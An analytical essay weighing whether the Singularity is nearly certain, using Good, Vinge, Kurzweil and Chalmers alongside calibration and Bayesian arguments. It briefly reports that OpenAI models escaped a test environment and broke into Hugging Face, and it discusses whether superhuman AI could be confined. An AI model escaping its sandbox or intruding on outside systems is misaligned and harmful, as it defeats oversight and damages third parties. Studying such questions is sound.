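# Whether the Singularity Is Nearly Certain: Expert Agreement, Track Record and the Evidence an Eventual Event Needs

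## What the prediction says

The Singularity is a hypothetical point when machines more intelligent than people take over the work of improving machines, and progress becomes too fast for people to follow or control. The idea began with a statistician and a science-fiction writer, and by 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were using the word in interviews. Some writers argue that self-modifying AI is certain to arrive eventually, since researchers agree that it is coming.

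That sentence makes two claims, that machines will one day improve themselves and that most researchers expect them to, and either could be true without the other. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine. Most participants agreed that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than the others assumed, which could put the computers of the time ten orders of magnitude short. Counting the participants on each side would have shown what they believed, but not how much a neuron computes. So the "because" in the sentence needs a reason to think that researchers who agree about this sort of question are usually right.

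### Where the idea came from

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

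Good used "unquestionably" only for a conditional claim, that the explosion would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. He was less certain that anyone would build one, calling it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, which commits him only to a probability above 50 percent.

Vinge supplied the name, which he first used in print in a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, according to his own list of his writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the 1993 essay, the Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a point past which "our old models must be discarded". He expected it within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage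 that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

That sentence also contains an "if", and Vinge took it seriously. He begins the same part of the essay by granting that the Singularity may never happen, and describes a world in which hardware stops improving because people fail to automate the design work. His *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) presents the Singularity as one scenario among several, and in 2007 he gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

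The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term "Singularity" with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In its first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, he defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases his prediction on a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which the power of technology grows exponentially. He compares it to lily pads that double every few days, so that a lake with less than 1 percent of its surface covered is seven doublings from being full. Kurzweil holds that the rate of progress itself doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade runs at twice the old rate and each later decade at twice the rate of the one before, the total is 10 ×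 (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years, but this depends on the doubling continuing all century. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the dates he drew from the trend as around 2029 for human-level AI and around 2045 for a merger of people with computers. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text from the University of Southern California, sums up the claim as a proof that the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable".

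None of these arguments relies on agreement among researchers. Good reasoned from what designing a machine involves, Vinge reasoned from competition, and Kurzweil extrapolated a curve. Kurzweil thought most experts were wrong. He complained of "scientist's pessimism" and wrote that almost everyone he met had a linear view of the future.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky found that people were conflating different ideas about the singularity. He sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim (Yudkowsky 2007).

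| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will differ in kind from the past | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable |
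| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits stop the process |

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending today's growth in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong Event Horizon view rules out such a forecast, and the strong Intelligence Explosion view implies that progress would outpace the curve. This matters for any appeal to consensus, because three researchers could all say that they believe in the Singularity while holding positions of which at most one can be true.

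### Four claims under one word

Even within Good's line of thought, people use the word for predictions of very different strength. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. AI-assisted AI research: AI systems speed up the human-led work of building better AI systems.
2. Autonomous self-improvement: AI systems design and build more capable successors, or modify themselves, without human researchers. When this repeats, its name is recursive self-improvement.
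3. Intelligence explosion: repeated self-improvement accelerates until AI is far more capable than any human.
4. The Singularity: the intelligence explosion causes a break in human history.

The phrase "self-modifying AI" only loosely describes autonomous self-improvement, because a program can change its own code without getting better, and a system can build a better successor without changing its own code. Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the field, distinguished several types of self-improving software and analysed the limits that computation places on them.

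In the summer of 2026, AI was roughly at the stage of assisting with research but not conducting it autonomously. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a group of Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research, and the agents got much further than two human researchers had in about a week. But as Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

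Autonomous self-improvement need not produce an intelligence explosion either. Suppose an AI system, with no human help, builds a successor that is 10 percent more capable. That successor builds one that is 5 percent more capable than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. The self-improvement never ends, but capability levels off about 21 percent above where it started. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* allows for a real case of this kind, in which the loop of AI improving AI software may be too weak to drive an explosion alone. An explosion would then have to wait until AI was also improving chip technology, and perhaps chip production.

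Vinge's essay includes an example of an intelligence explosion without a Singularity. The engineer Eric Drexler agreed with him that superhuman intelligences would arrive soon, but argued that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. In that scenario, machines far exceed human intelligence and people still direct human affairs. Vinge thought confinement was impractical, and he may well have been right, but this is a claim about control, and it needs its own argument even after someone has established that the explosion will happen.

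The philosopher David Chalmers, who later turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument, distinguishes three senses of "singularity" in *The Singularity* (2010): a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable results), a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion) and a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense comes from a mathematical series. If one generation of machines takes two years to design the next, and every generation works twice as fast as its parent, the design times are 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers granted that physics rules this out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever heading for infinity at a fixed date, and that the infinite version requires the time each cycle of improvement takes to shrink rapidly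 towards zero. An objection to infinite growth therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

### Deadlines and degrees of belief

Each of these claims can be made with or without a deadline. "An AI system will design its successor unaided by 2035" is a dated claim, which can be checked at the start of 2036. "An AI system will some day design its successor unaided" is an eventual claim, which can't be refuted by waiting. The eventual claim is also safer, because it is true if the dated one is. A person can consistently be confident of the eventual claim and think the dated one unlikely. Chalmers acknowledged how much the choice of period matters. He allowed centuries for human-level AI where many advocates had allowed decades, and remarked that this made the prediction "conservative rather than radical".

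A claim is separate from a person's credence in it, which is the probability they give it. Chalmers put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half. Near-certainty here means a credence of 95 percent or more. Literal certainty is a credence of 100 percent, which no evidence can lower. Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who treats probabilities as beliefs to revise when evidence comes in. According to a Gizmodo article, he did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that new data could still change his mind. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gives 90 percent to each of a hundred predictions and about ninety come true, the forecaster is well calibrated. One forecast of a one-off event reveals very little about calibration. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent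 machine, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see about four in ten of their 60 percent predictions fail.

### The word in 2026

On 20 May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". On 22 July Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity". In a podcast interview released three days later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity". OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during a security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the world might be in the early stages of an intelligence explosion if the industry's leaders were right.

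Altman had been more careful a year earlier. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said that this was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code autonomously. He was describing something close to AI-assisted AI research, so he was giving the weakest of the four claims the name of the strongest. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's answer when asked whether the Singularity had arrived: "No, and nor does Altman". Russell was pointing to Altman's forecast that AI would do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

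In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of these executives had said what they meant by "Singularity", so he tried several definitions. If it means technology beyond human control, he argued, it has not happened, because people can still switch the systems off. If it means Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, that has plainly not happened either. He also thought it laughable to claim that anything yet matched Good's ultraintelligent machine. His objection was to the claimed date, and he did not rule out superintelligence some day, though most likely not in this decade.

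In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter start from the original idea, which on their reading has two features: the system repeatedly improves itself, and machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. They deny that today's systems have either. A language model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. AI does help to generate training data and write the code around a model, but always within a process that humans started. This last point seems to merit more weight than the one about fixed settings, because Good's machine only had to design another machine, not alter itself. Riemer and Peter also hold that human and machine intelligence do not lie on a single scale, so it makes no sense to talk of one "surpassing" the other. That objection weakens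 loose claims that machines are catching up, but it is less effective against Good, because he required a machine that is better at every intellectual activity, which would put it ahead on any scale.

Experts can also agree on a test and still disagree about whether it has been met. TechCentral asked two South African experts, Steven Boykey Sidley and Benjamin Rosman, whether the Singularity had begun. Both accepted recursive self-improvement as the test, but Sidley concluded that it had begun and Rosman that it had not. Sidley's main evidence that it was already under way was a forecast of autonomous self-improvement. He said the next version of Claude "will be designed and written by" Claude, with human oversight only at the edges.

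## What it takes to call an event nearly certain

Anyone who calls the Singularity nearly certain has given it a probability, even without stating a number. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have had to decide which numbers such phrases stand for, because governments act on what they write.

Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* for giving words of probability fixed meanings. He imagined an officer describing aerial photographs. The officer first reports a fact, that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. He then says that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. He needs the qualifier because, although the only aircraft there are military, Kent thought such evidence takes the case about 90 percent of the way. Finally, he says that the country could lengthen its runways and that "sooner or later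 they probably will". Kent considered this an estimate made with almost no evidence, since the country might not have decided yet. Even though the estimate sets no deadline, the strongest word Kent allowed for it was "probably". The Singularity also depends partly on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make.

In Kent's table, "almost certain" means 93 percent, give or take about 6. The current American standard, *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in 2015, puts "almost certain" or "nearly certain" at 95 to 99 percent, the highest of its seven bands. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a higher top band. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "virtually certain" as 99 to 100 percent, with "extremely likely"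 as an optional term for 95 percent and above. Kent listed "virtually certain" as a synonym for "almost certain", so the term could mean as little as 87 percent to him and at least 99 percent to a climate scientist.

| Probability | Odds in favour | Failures in 1,000 such claims | ODNI | Mastrandrea and colleagues | Kent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 100 | very likely | very likely | almost certain |
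| 95% | 19 to 1 | 50 | almost certain (lower edge) | extremely likely | almost certain |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 | almost certain (upper edge) | virtually certain | almost certain (upper edge) |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1 | no term | virtually certain | no term |

Going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the odds by eleven and requires ruling out nine-tenths of the ways the claim could fail. The 95 percent threshold for near-certainty is the bottom of ODNI's top band, and the stricter 99 percent threshold is where the IPCC's "virtually certain" starts.

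Both bodies also separate an event's likelihood from the strength of the grounds for estimating it. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. In the IPCC scheme, confidence depends on the evidence and on how far experts agree, and authors should have high or very high confidence before they give an event a likelihood. Wide agreement on limited evidence would therefore not normally be enough for "virtually certain". Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors to report the certainty of a conditional finding separately from that of its condition, and Good's "unquestionably" should be read that way. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that critics found the IPCC framework inconsistently applied and its scales hard to tell apart, and that the panel had not updated it since 2010.

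### Why a prediction never reaches 100 percent

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the advice never to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone doesn't settle. Oliver Cromwell had begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that it was mistaken. The reason for the rule lies in Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. If H is the claim and E the evidence, then

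P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. If P(H) is 1, then P(not H) is 0. The second term in the denominator disappears, and the answer is 1 whatever the evidence was. Someone who began at 100 percent on the Singularity would still be there after a century in which AI research went nowhere. Someone who began at 99 percent could learn from that century. If a stall that long were a thousand times more probable in a world where the Singularity never comes, their credence would fall to about 9 percent.

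Yudkowsky (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, applied the same reasoning to arithmetic. He thought that 2 + 2 = 4 is always and exactly true, but that his confidence in it should stop short of 100 percent because he could be misremembering or hallucinating the evidence. He argued that anyone who claims 99.99 percent confidence is claiming they could make 10,000 independent statements, each as secure as this one, with about one error. At 99.9999 percent, they would have to make a million statements with about one error, which would take about a year of talking for sixteen hours a day at one statement every twenty seconds. He doubted that anyone could reach even 99.99 percent for "53 is a prime number".

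Chris Hallquist disagreed about the prime number, 53, in *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain* (2013). A number that is not prime must have a prime factor no bigger than its square root, and the square root of 53 is less than 8. So only four candidates need checking (2, 3, 5 and 7), and none of them divides 53. Hallquist accepted that nothing is 100 percent certain, but he argued that people can often justify odds far above a million to one. He seems to be right about 53, since the argument fits in two lines and anyone can repeat it.

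Some claims about the physical world are also practically certain. Nobody hedges about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as fact when the evidence and understanding are overwhelming, and Kent's office did the same with the claim that Stalin was in charge of the Soviet Union. So the ban on 100 percent is not by itself a reason to avoid flat statements about the future.

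We can say flatly that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen more than a trillion times, physicists understand why, and nothing anyone decides tonight can stop it. The Singularity has never happened, researchers dispute the mechanism, and people could decide to prevent it. A writer who wants to treat it as equally certain needs other evidence of comparable strength.

### What overstatement costs

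One way to measure the harm in rounding 90 percent up to 99 is the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a loss of −ln(q), where q is the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave an event 99 percent has a loss of 0.01 if it happens and 4.61 if it doesn't. At 90 percent, the losses are 0.11 and 2.30.

Suppose the true probability is 90 percent. The expected losses are then:

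- stating 90 percent: 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.33
- stating 99 percent: 0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 4.605 ≈ 0.47
- stating 99.9 percent: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 6.908 ≈ 0.69

The last figure is almost the same as the loss from saying 50 percent every time, so a forecaster who inflates 90 percent to 99.9 percent scores about as well as one who has no idea. Stating 100 percent is worse still, because a single failure makes the loss infinite. Expected loss is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability, but understating a high probability adds less loss than overstating it. Saying 90 percent when the truth is 99 adds about 0.07 to the expected loss, while saying 99 percent when the truth is 90 adds about 0.14.

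A forecaster who gives an event a 99.9 percent chance scores very badly only if the event doesn't happen. A forecast of a Singularity with no deadline can never be marked wrong, which is a reason to look harder at the evidence behind it.

### People who say they are certain

People who say they are certain are wrong more often than they expect. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, describes a 1960 experiment in which subjects estimated the probability that they could spell a word correctly. When they put it at 100 percent, they were right only 80 percent of the time. Nielsen adds that researchers have reported similar effects for many other kinds of problem.

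A reader of Nielsen's essay asked whether the subjects had any reason to be honest. Unless an experiment penalises false reports of confidence, people may state a number they don't believe. Nielsen recalled an experiment that involved gambling, but couldn't remember whether real money was at stake. The objection is fair, and it also applies to published predictions of the Singularity, because forecasters face no penalty for exaggerating.

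We can't use the 80 percent figure as a general discount on other people's certainty. People practise spelling for years while teachers correct them, but nobody gets that sort of feedback on predictions about unprecedented events. I would guess that calibration is worse for those predictions, but a spelling test can't establish that. Yudkowsky was reluctant even to describe the calibration research because he had noticed that people used it to dismiss opponents and forgot it when judging their own opinions. Overconfidence is as much a risk for someone who is sure that the Singularity will never happen as for someone who is sure that it will.

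Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. To counter this, they suggest that each member write down an estimate before the discussion begins. They also warn that experts underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not fully understanding how a system works.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a perfectly calibrated person may be relying on a faulty argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to a probability. They were thinking about catastrophes such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, where experts calculate a tiny risk. Their point was that such a calculation gives the probability of the event if the argument is sound. The probability that people actually want has to cover the other case as well:

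P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of the catastrophe at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the reader should put the overall risk about a thousand times higher than the report does.

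This makes very small probabilities hard to believe, even though they are easy to produce. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. *probability a number is prime* (2010) raises the same doubt about a test that leaves a chance of less than 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> that a large number isn't prime. The computer running the test is surely more likely than that to have a bug. Ord and colleagues mention an error in a search routine in Java's standard libraries that went unnoticed for nine years.

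They point out that very high probabilities suffer in the same way, and this is the case that matters for the Singularity. Take an argument that gives it a probability of 99.9 percent. Suppose the argument is 90 percent likely to be sound, and that if it is unsound the chance of a Singularity is 50 percent. Then

P(X) = 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.949

or 94.9 percent, just short of the 95 percent bar. Making the argument's own number more impressive would hardly help. If it proved the Singularity outright, with a probability of 100 percent, the total would still be only 95 percent. The way to get higher is to become surer that the argument is sound. With the same 50 percent to fall back on, reaching 99 percent takes an argument that is at least 98.2 percent likely to be sound.

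The total also depends on the fallback figure. Someone with good separate reasons to expect a Singularity might set that figure at 80 percent, which raises the total to 97.9 percent. Someone with little reason to expect one apart from this argument might set it at 20 percent, for a total of 91.9 percent.

Doubt about an argument hardly lowers a modest prediction. If the argument gives 60 percent and the other figures stay the same, the total is 59 percent. So a fair amount of doubt about Good's reasoning is compatible with his "more probable than not", but not with "nearly certain".

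Ord and colleagues used the retraction rate of published papers as a minimum for how often arguments are unsound. In a large biomedical database the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model gave a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received the scrutiny that the leading ones get. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the real rate of flawed papers must be higher. They also collected higher error rates from other work. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, and roughly 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, though mostly from rounding and copying.

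These rates don't transfer directly to arguments about the Singularity, which involve very little calculation. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations, and the argument is sound only if all three are correct. The weak point in Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress, for example, is the model, not the arithmetic. For a philosophical argument about an unprecedented event, a 90 percent chance of being sound is more likely too high than too low.

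Ord and colleagues argue that a high probability can be justified even though any argument may be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments are each 90 percent likely to be sound, the chance that both are unsound is only 1 percent. If either one, when sound, would make the event 99.9 percent likely, the overall probability rises to 99.4 percent. This works only if the arguments are independent. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil reasoned in different ways, but all three assumed that people can build a machine that outperforms humans, and if that is wrong, all three arguments fail. Likewise, if a thousand researchers believe the Singularity is coming because they have all read Good, they are relying on one argument.

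### Extraordinary claims and where to start

How much evidence a claim needs also depends on how plausible it was to begin with. This is the sensible core of the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reads "extraordinary" as having a low prior probability, which is the probability a claim has before the evidence comes in. Bayes' theorem then gives the slogan an exact meaning:

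odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 95 percent is the same as odds of 19 to 1. To reach it, a claim that starts at 50 percent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, and one that starts at 1 percent needs a ratio of 1,881.

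| Starting probability | Ratio needed for 95% | Ratio needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 7 | 37 |
| 50% | 19 | 99 |
| 10% | 171 | 891 |
| 1% | 1,881 | 9,801 |
| 0.2% | 9,481 | 49,401 |

People disagree about which row the Singularity belongs in. Thorstad gives it a low prior because it requires extremely fast and sustained growth in machine intelligence. Nielsen thought that very low numbers are as hard to defend as very high ones. He split a Singularity within 100 years into three steps: people build human-level AI, that AI rapidly improves itself, and the result transforms the world. He argued that giving the first step only 1 percent would require knowing something deep about how human thought works that nobody yet knows, while giving it 99 percent would require knowing that no unforeseen obstacle lies ahead and that civilisation won't suffer a major collapse first. He therefore thought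 a reasonable person could give each of the first two steps anything from 10 to 90 percent, and the third 20 to 90 percent. Multiplied together, these give a range of 0.2 to 73 percent.

One reader worried that Nielsen's method would give a respectable probability to any fantasy about which people know little, such as a teapot orbiting Saturn. Nielsen replied that people know enough about the few missions to Saturn, and about how carefully engineers control a spacecraft's weight, to be very sure that no teapot is there.

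The other complaint is harder to answer. If each step gets a wide range simply because it is a step, the result depends on how many steps the author chooses. Splitting the third step into two, each with a range of 20 to 90 percent, would turn its range into 4 to 81 percent. Nielsen had already pointed out, correctly, that adding a step doesn't alter the true probability. But it does alter the range his method produces, so 0.2 and 73 percent are only rough limits.

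Separating the claims resolves part of the disagreement. AI-assisted AI research is not extraordinary, because people have used computers to help design computers for decades. Autonomous self-improvement is a stronger claim, but it doesn't require anything to grow at an unusual rate. Thorstad's low prior applies to the intelligence explosion, and to the Singularity that depends on it. How plausible the explosion looks also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases with which a new prediction is compared. It may look fairly plausible alongside other machines that engineers thought they could build, but much less so alongside other quantities that people expected to keep growing faster and faster.

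The highest probability Nielsen considered reasonable was 73 percent, and someone starting there would still need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7 to reach near-certainty. Dramatic evidence doesn't always have a high ratio. Anyone would expect rapidly rising test scores, for instance, whether an intelligence explosion were ten years away or AI progress were going to level off in ten years, so the scores do little to raise the odds of one over the other.

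## The argument that it will happen, premise by premise

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. In 2010 Chalmers rewrote the argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* gathered commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers and others in a symposium, and in 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 of them. In the symposium's opening essay, *Introduction*, Awret (2012) credits Chalmers with the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the idea.

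Chalmers uses "AI" more narrowly than usual, to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

| Step | Claim | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence premise | There will be AI | before long (within centuries) | absent defeaters |
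| Extension premise | If there is AI, there will be AI+ | soon after (within decades) | absent defeaters |
| Amplification premise | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | soon after (within decades) | absent defeaters |
| Conclusion | There will be AI++ | before too long (the three periods added together) | absent defeaters |

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. Human engineers could make the equivalence and extension premises true without self-improving AI. Only the amplification premise involves self-improvement, and it depends on a "proportionality thesis" that more intelligent designers can build proportionately more intelligent systems.

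One objection is that nobody has defined intelligence, so "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" has no clear meaning, and the comparison with a mouse is only an analogy. Chalmers therefore restated the argument without the word. His version needs a capacity, G, such that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it, and a capacity that people care about, H, which rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability, for instance, and H some kind of reasoning. This answers the objection, but anyone using this version has to show that H rises with G. People who talk about intelligence in general can assume such a link, taking it for granted that a brilliant programmer of machines would also be a brilliant scientist.

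### Copying a brain

The first of two arguments for the equivalence premise, the emulation argument, is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it before long, and an emulation of it would be AI. Emulating a brain here means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers thinks the brain is a machine because every organ of the body seems to be a system of parts that obey physical laws. He thinks people will be able to emulate it because they keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he sees no limit to that progress.

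Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI doesn't have to be a computer. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules, but that leaves room for processes like those in artificial neural networks. Penrose thought the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he still regarded it as a mechanical system. In either case, engineers could build a machine that uses the same processes as the brain.

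The reply works better against Dreyfus than against Penrose. Researchers already knew how to build neural networks in 2010, but if Penrose were right, engineers would first have to find a still unidentified quantum process in the brain and then learn to build with it. Past progress in computer simulation is no guide to how long that would take. AI would still be possible, but there would be little reason to expect it "before long".

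John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulated brain might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. That seems fair, since a machine that designs better machines will change the world whether or not it understands what it is doing. He finds it harder to dismiss the possibility that something non-physical affects the brain in a way that nobody could emulate. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

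Some commentators raised more practical doubts. The AI researcher Francis Heylighen argued, in Awret's summary, that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers answered that people could simulate the surroundings too, though this would take more computing power. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers replied with a rough timetable. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall structure, and a century after that for the body and its environment.

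That puts emulation at around 2300. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". They show how much time "before long" allows. The claim has a deadline, but nobody now alive will live to check it, so in practice it is close to claiming that the event will happen eventually.

### Repeating what evolution did

According to the evolutionary argument, evolution produced human-level intelligence through natural processes and without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

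But evolution may have produced human intelligence by luck. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two possibilities. In the first, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life end up with an intelligent species. In the second, intelligence takes so much luck that it appears on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Either way, anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence did appear, so the fact that humans evolved doesn't by itself favour the easy path over the lucky one.

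This is called an observation selection effect, and philosophers disagree about how to reason with it. According to the self-indication assumption, people should take their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, the universe contains far more observers, so the assumption strongly favours that hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom note that it does so almost before anyone has looked at the evidence, which some people find objectionable. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the assumption.

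Anyone who rejects the self-indication assumption has to look for evidence in other species. Octopuses are quite intelligent, and they evolved separately from the line that led to humans. Humans would have been here to ask the question even if octopuses had stayed stupid, so the selection effect can't explain octopuses' intelligence. However, octopuses only show that intelligence like theirs is fairly easy to evolve. The step from clever animals to people may still have taken luck. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the assumption, the evidence rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve, but is still consistent with its being exceedingly hard. They still think evolution should make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible. Awret reports their finding more strongly than they do, saying they concluded that human-level intelligence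 is not exceedingly improbable on an Earth-like planet.

Even if evolution had an easy time, engineers might not. One way for them to exploit its success would be to rerun it on a computer, with a population of programs that vary and compete. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the cost from the number of neurons alive on Earth at any one time. They started with about 10<sup>24</sup> for insects and raised this tenfold, to 10<sup>25</sup>, to allow for all other animals. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life. If each neuron takes 1,000 operations per second to simulate, the total is

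10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> operations per second.

The estimates range from 10<sup>31</sup> with a simpler model of a neuron to 10<sup>44</sup> with a more detailed one. The most powerful supercomputer of the time reached 10<sup>16</sup>, which was 15 to 28 factors of ten too low. Ordinary computers were then gaining one factor of ten about every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would add about 15 factors of ten.

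Engineers could save some of this effort because evolution didn't select only for intelligence. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the savings would amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

The alternative is to treat evolution's success as a sign that the problem isn't terribly hard, and to trust engineers to find their own solution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this trust needs separate evidence. Someone who is optimistic enough about AI researchers doesn't need the evolutionary argument at all.

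In his reply, Chalmers relied mainly on the emulation argument and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, because one sound argument for the premise is enough. That is correct, but a reader who is only fairly sure that the emulation argument is sound loses the support of a second. The two arguments were not fully independent anyway, since both assume that human intelligence is the product of a mechanical process.

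### Going beyond human level

Chalmers doubts that machines would reach human level and stop there, because people usually improve on a computer product soon after it appears. His case for the extension premise depends on whether people create AI by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems.

Not every method of creating human-level intelligence is extendible. People already create it by having children, but Chalmers observes that better sex would not make the babies geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because making an already accurate emulation of an average brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent.

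Emulation is the main reason to believe the equivalence premise, but of the routes to AI it gives the least support to the extension premise. Chalmers expects emulation to lead to another, extendible method. Emulated brains could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, people could modify them, and researchers would learn a lot about how thinking works by experimenting on them. All this is plausible, but it is an additional prediction about what researchers would discover, and the emulation argument doesn't establish it.

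The premise looks much more likely to be true if AI comes from machine learning, where a program acquires its abilities from data or experience. Researchers could then improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers thinks that if AI is possible, learning or artificial evolution should be able to produce it.

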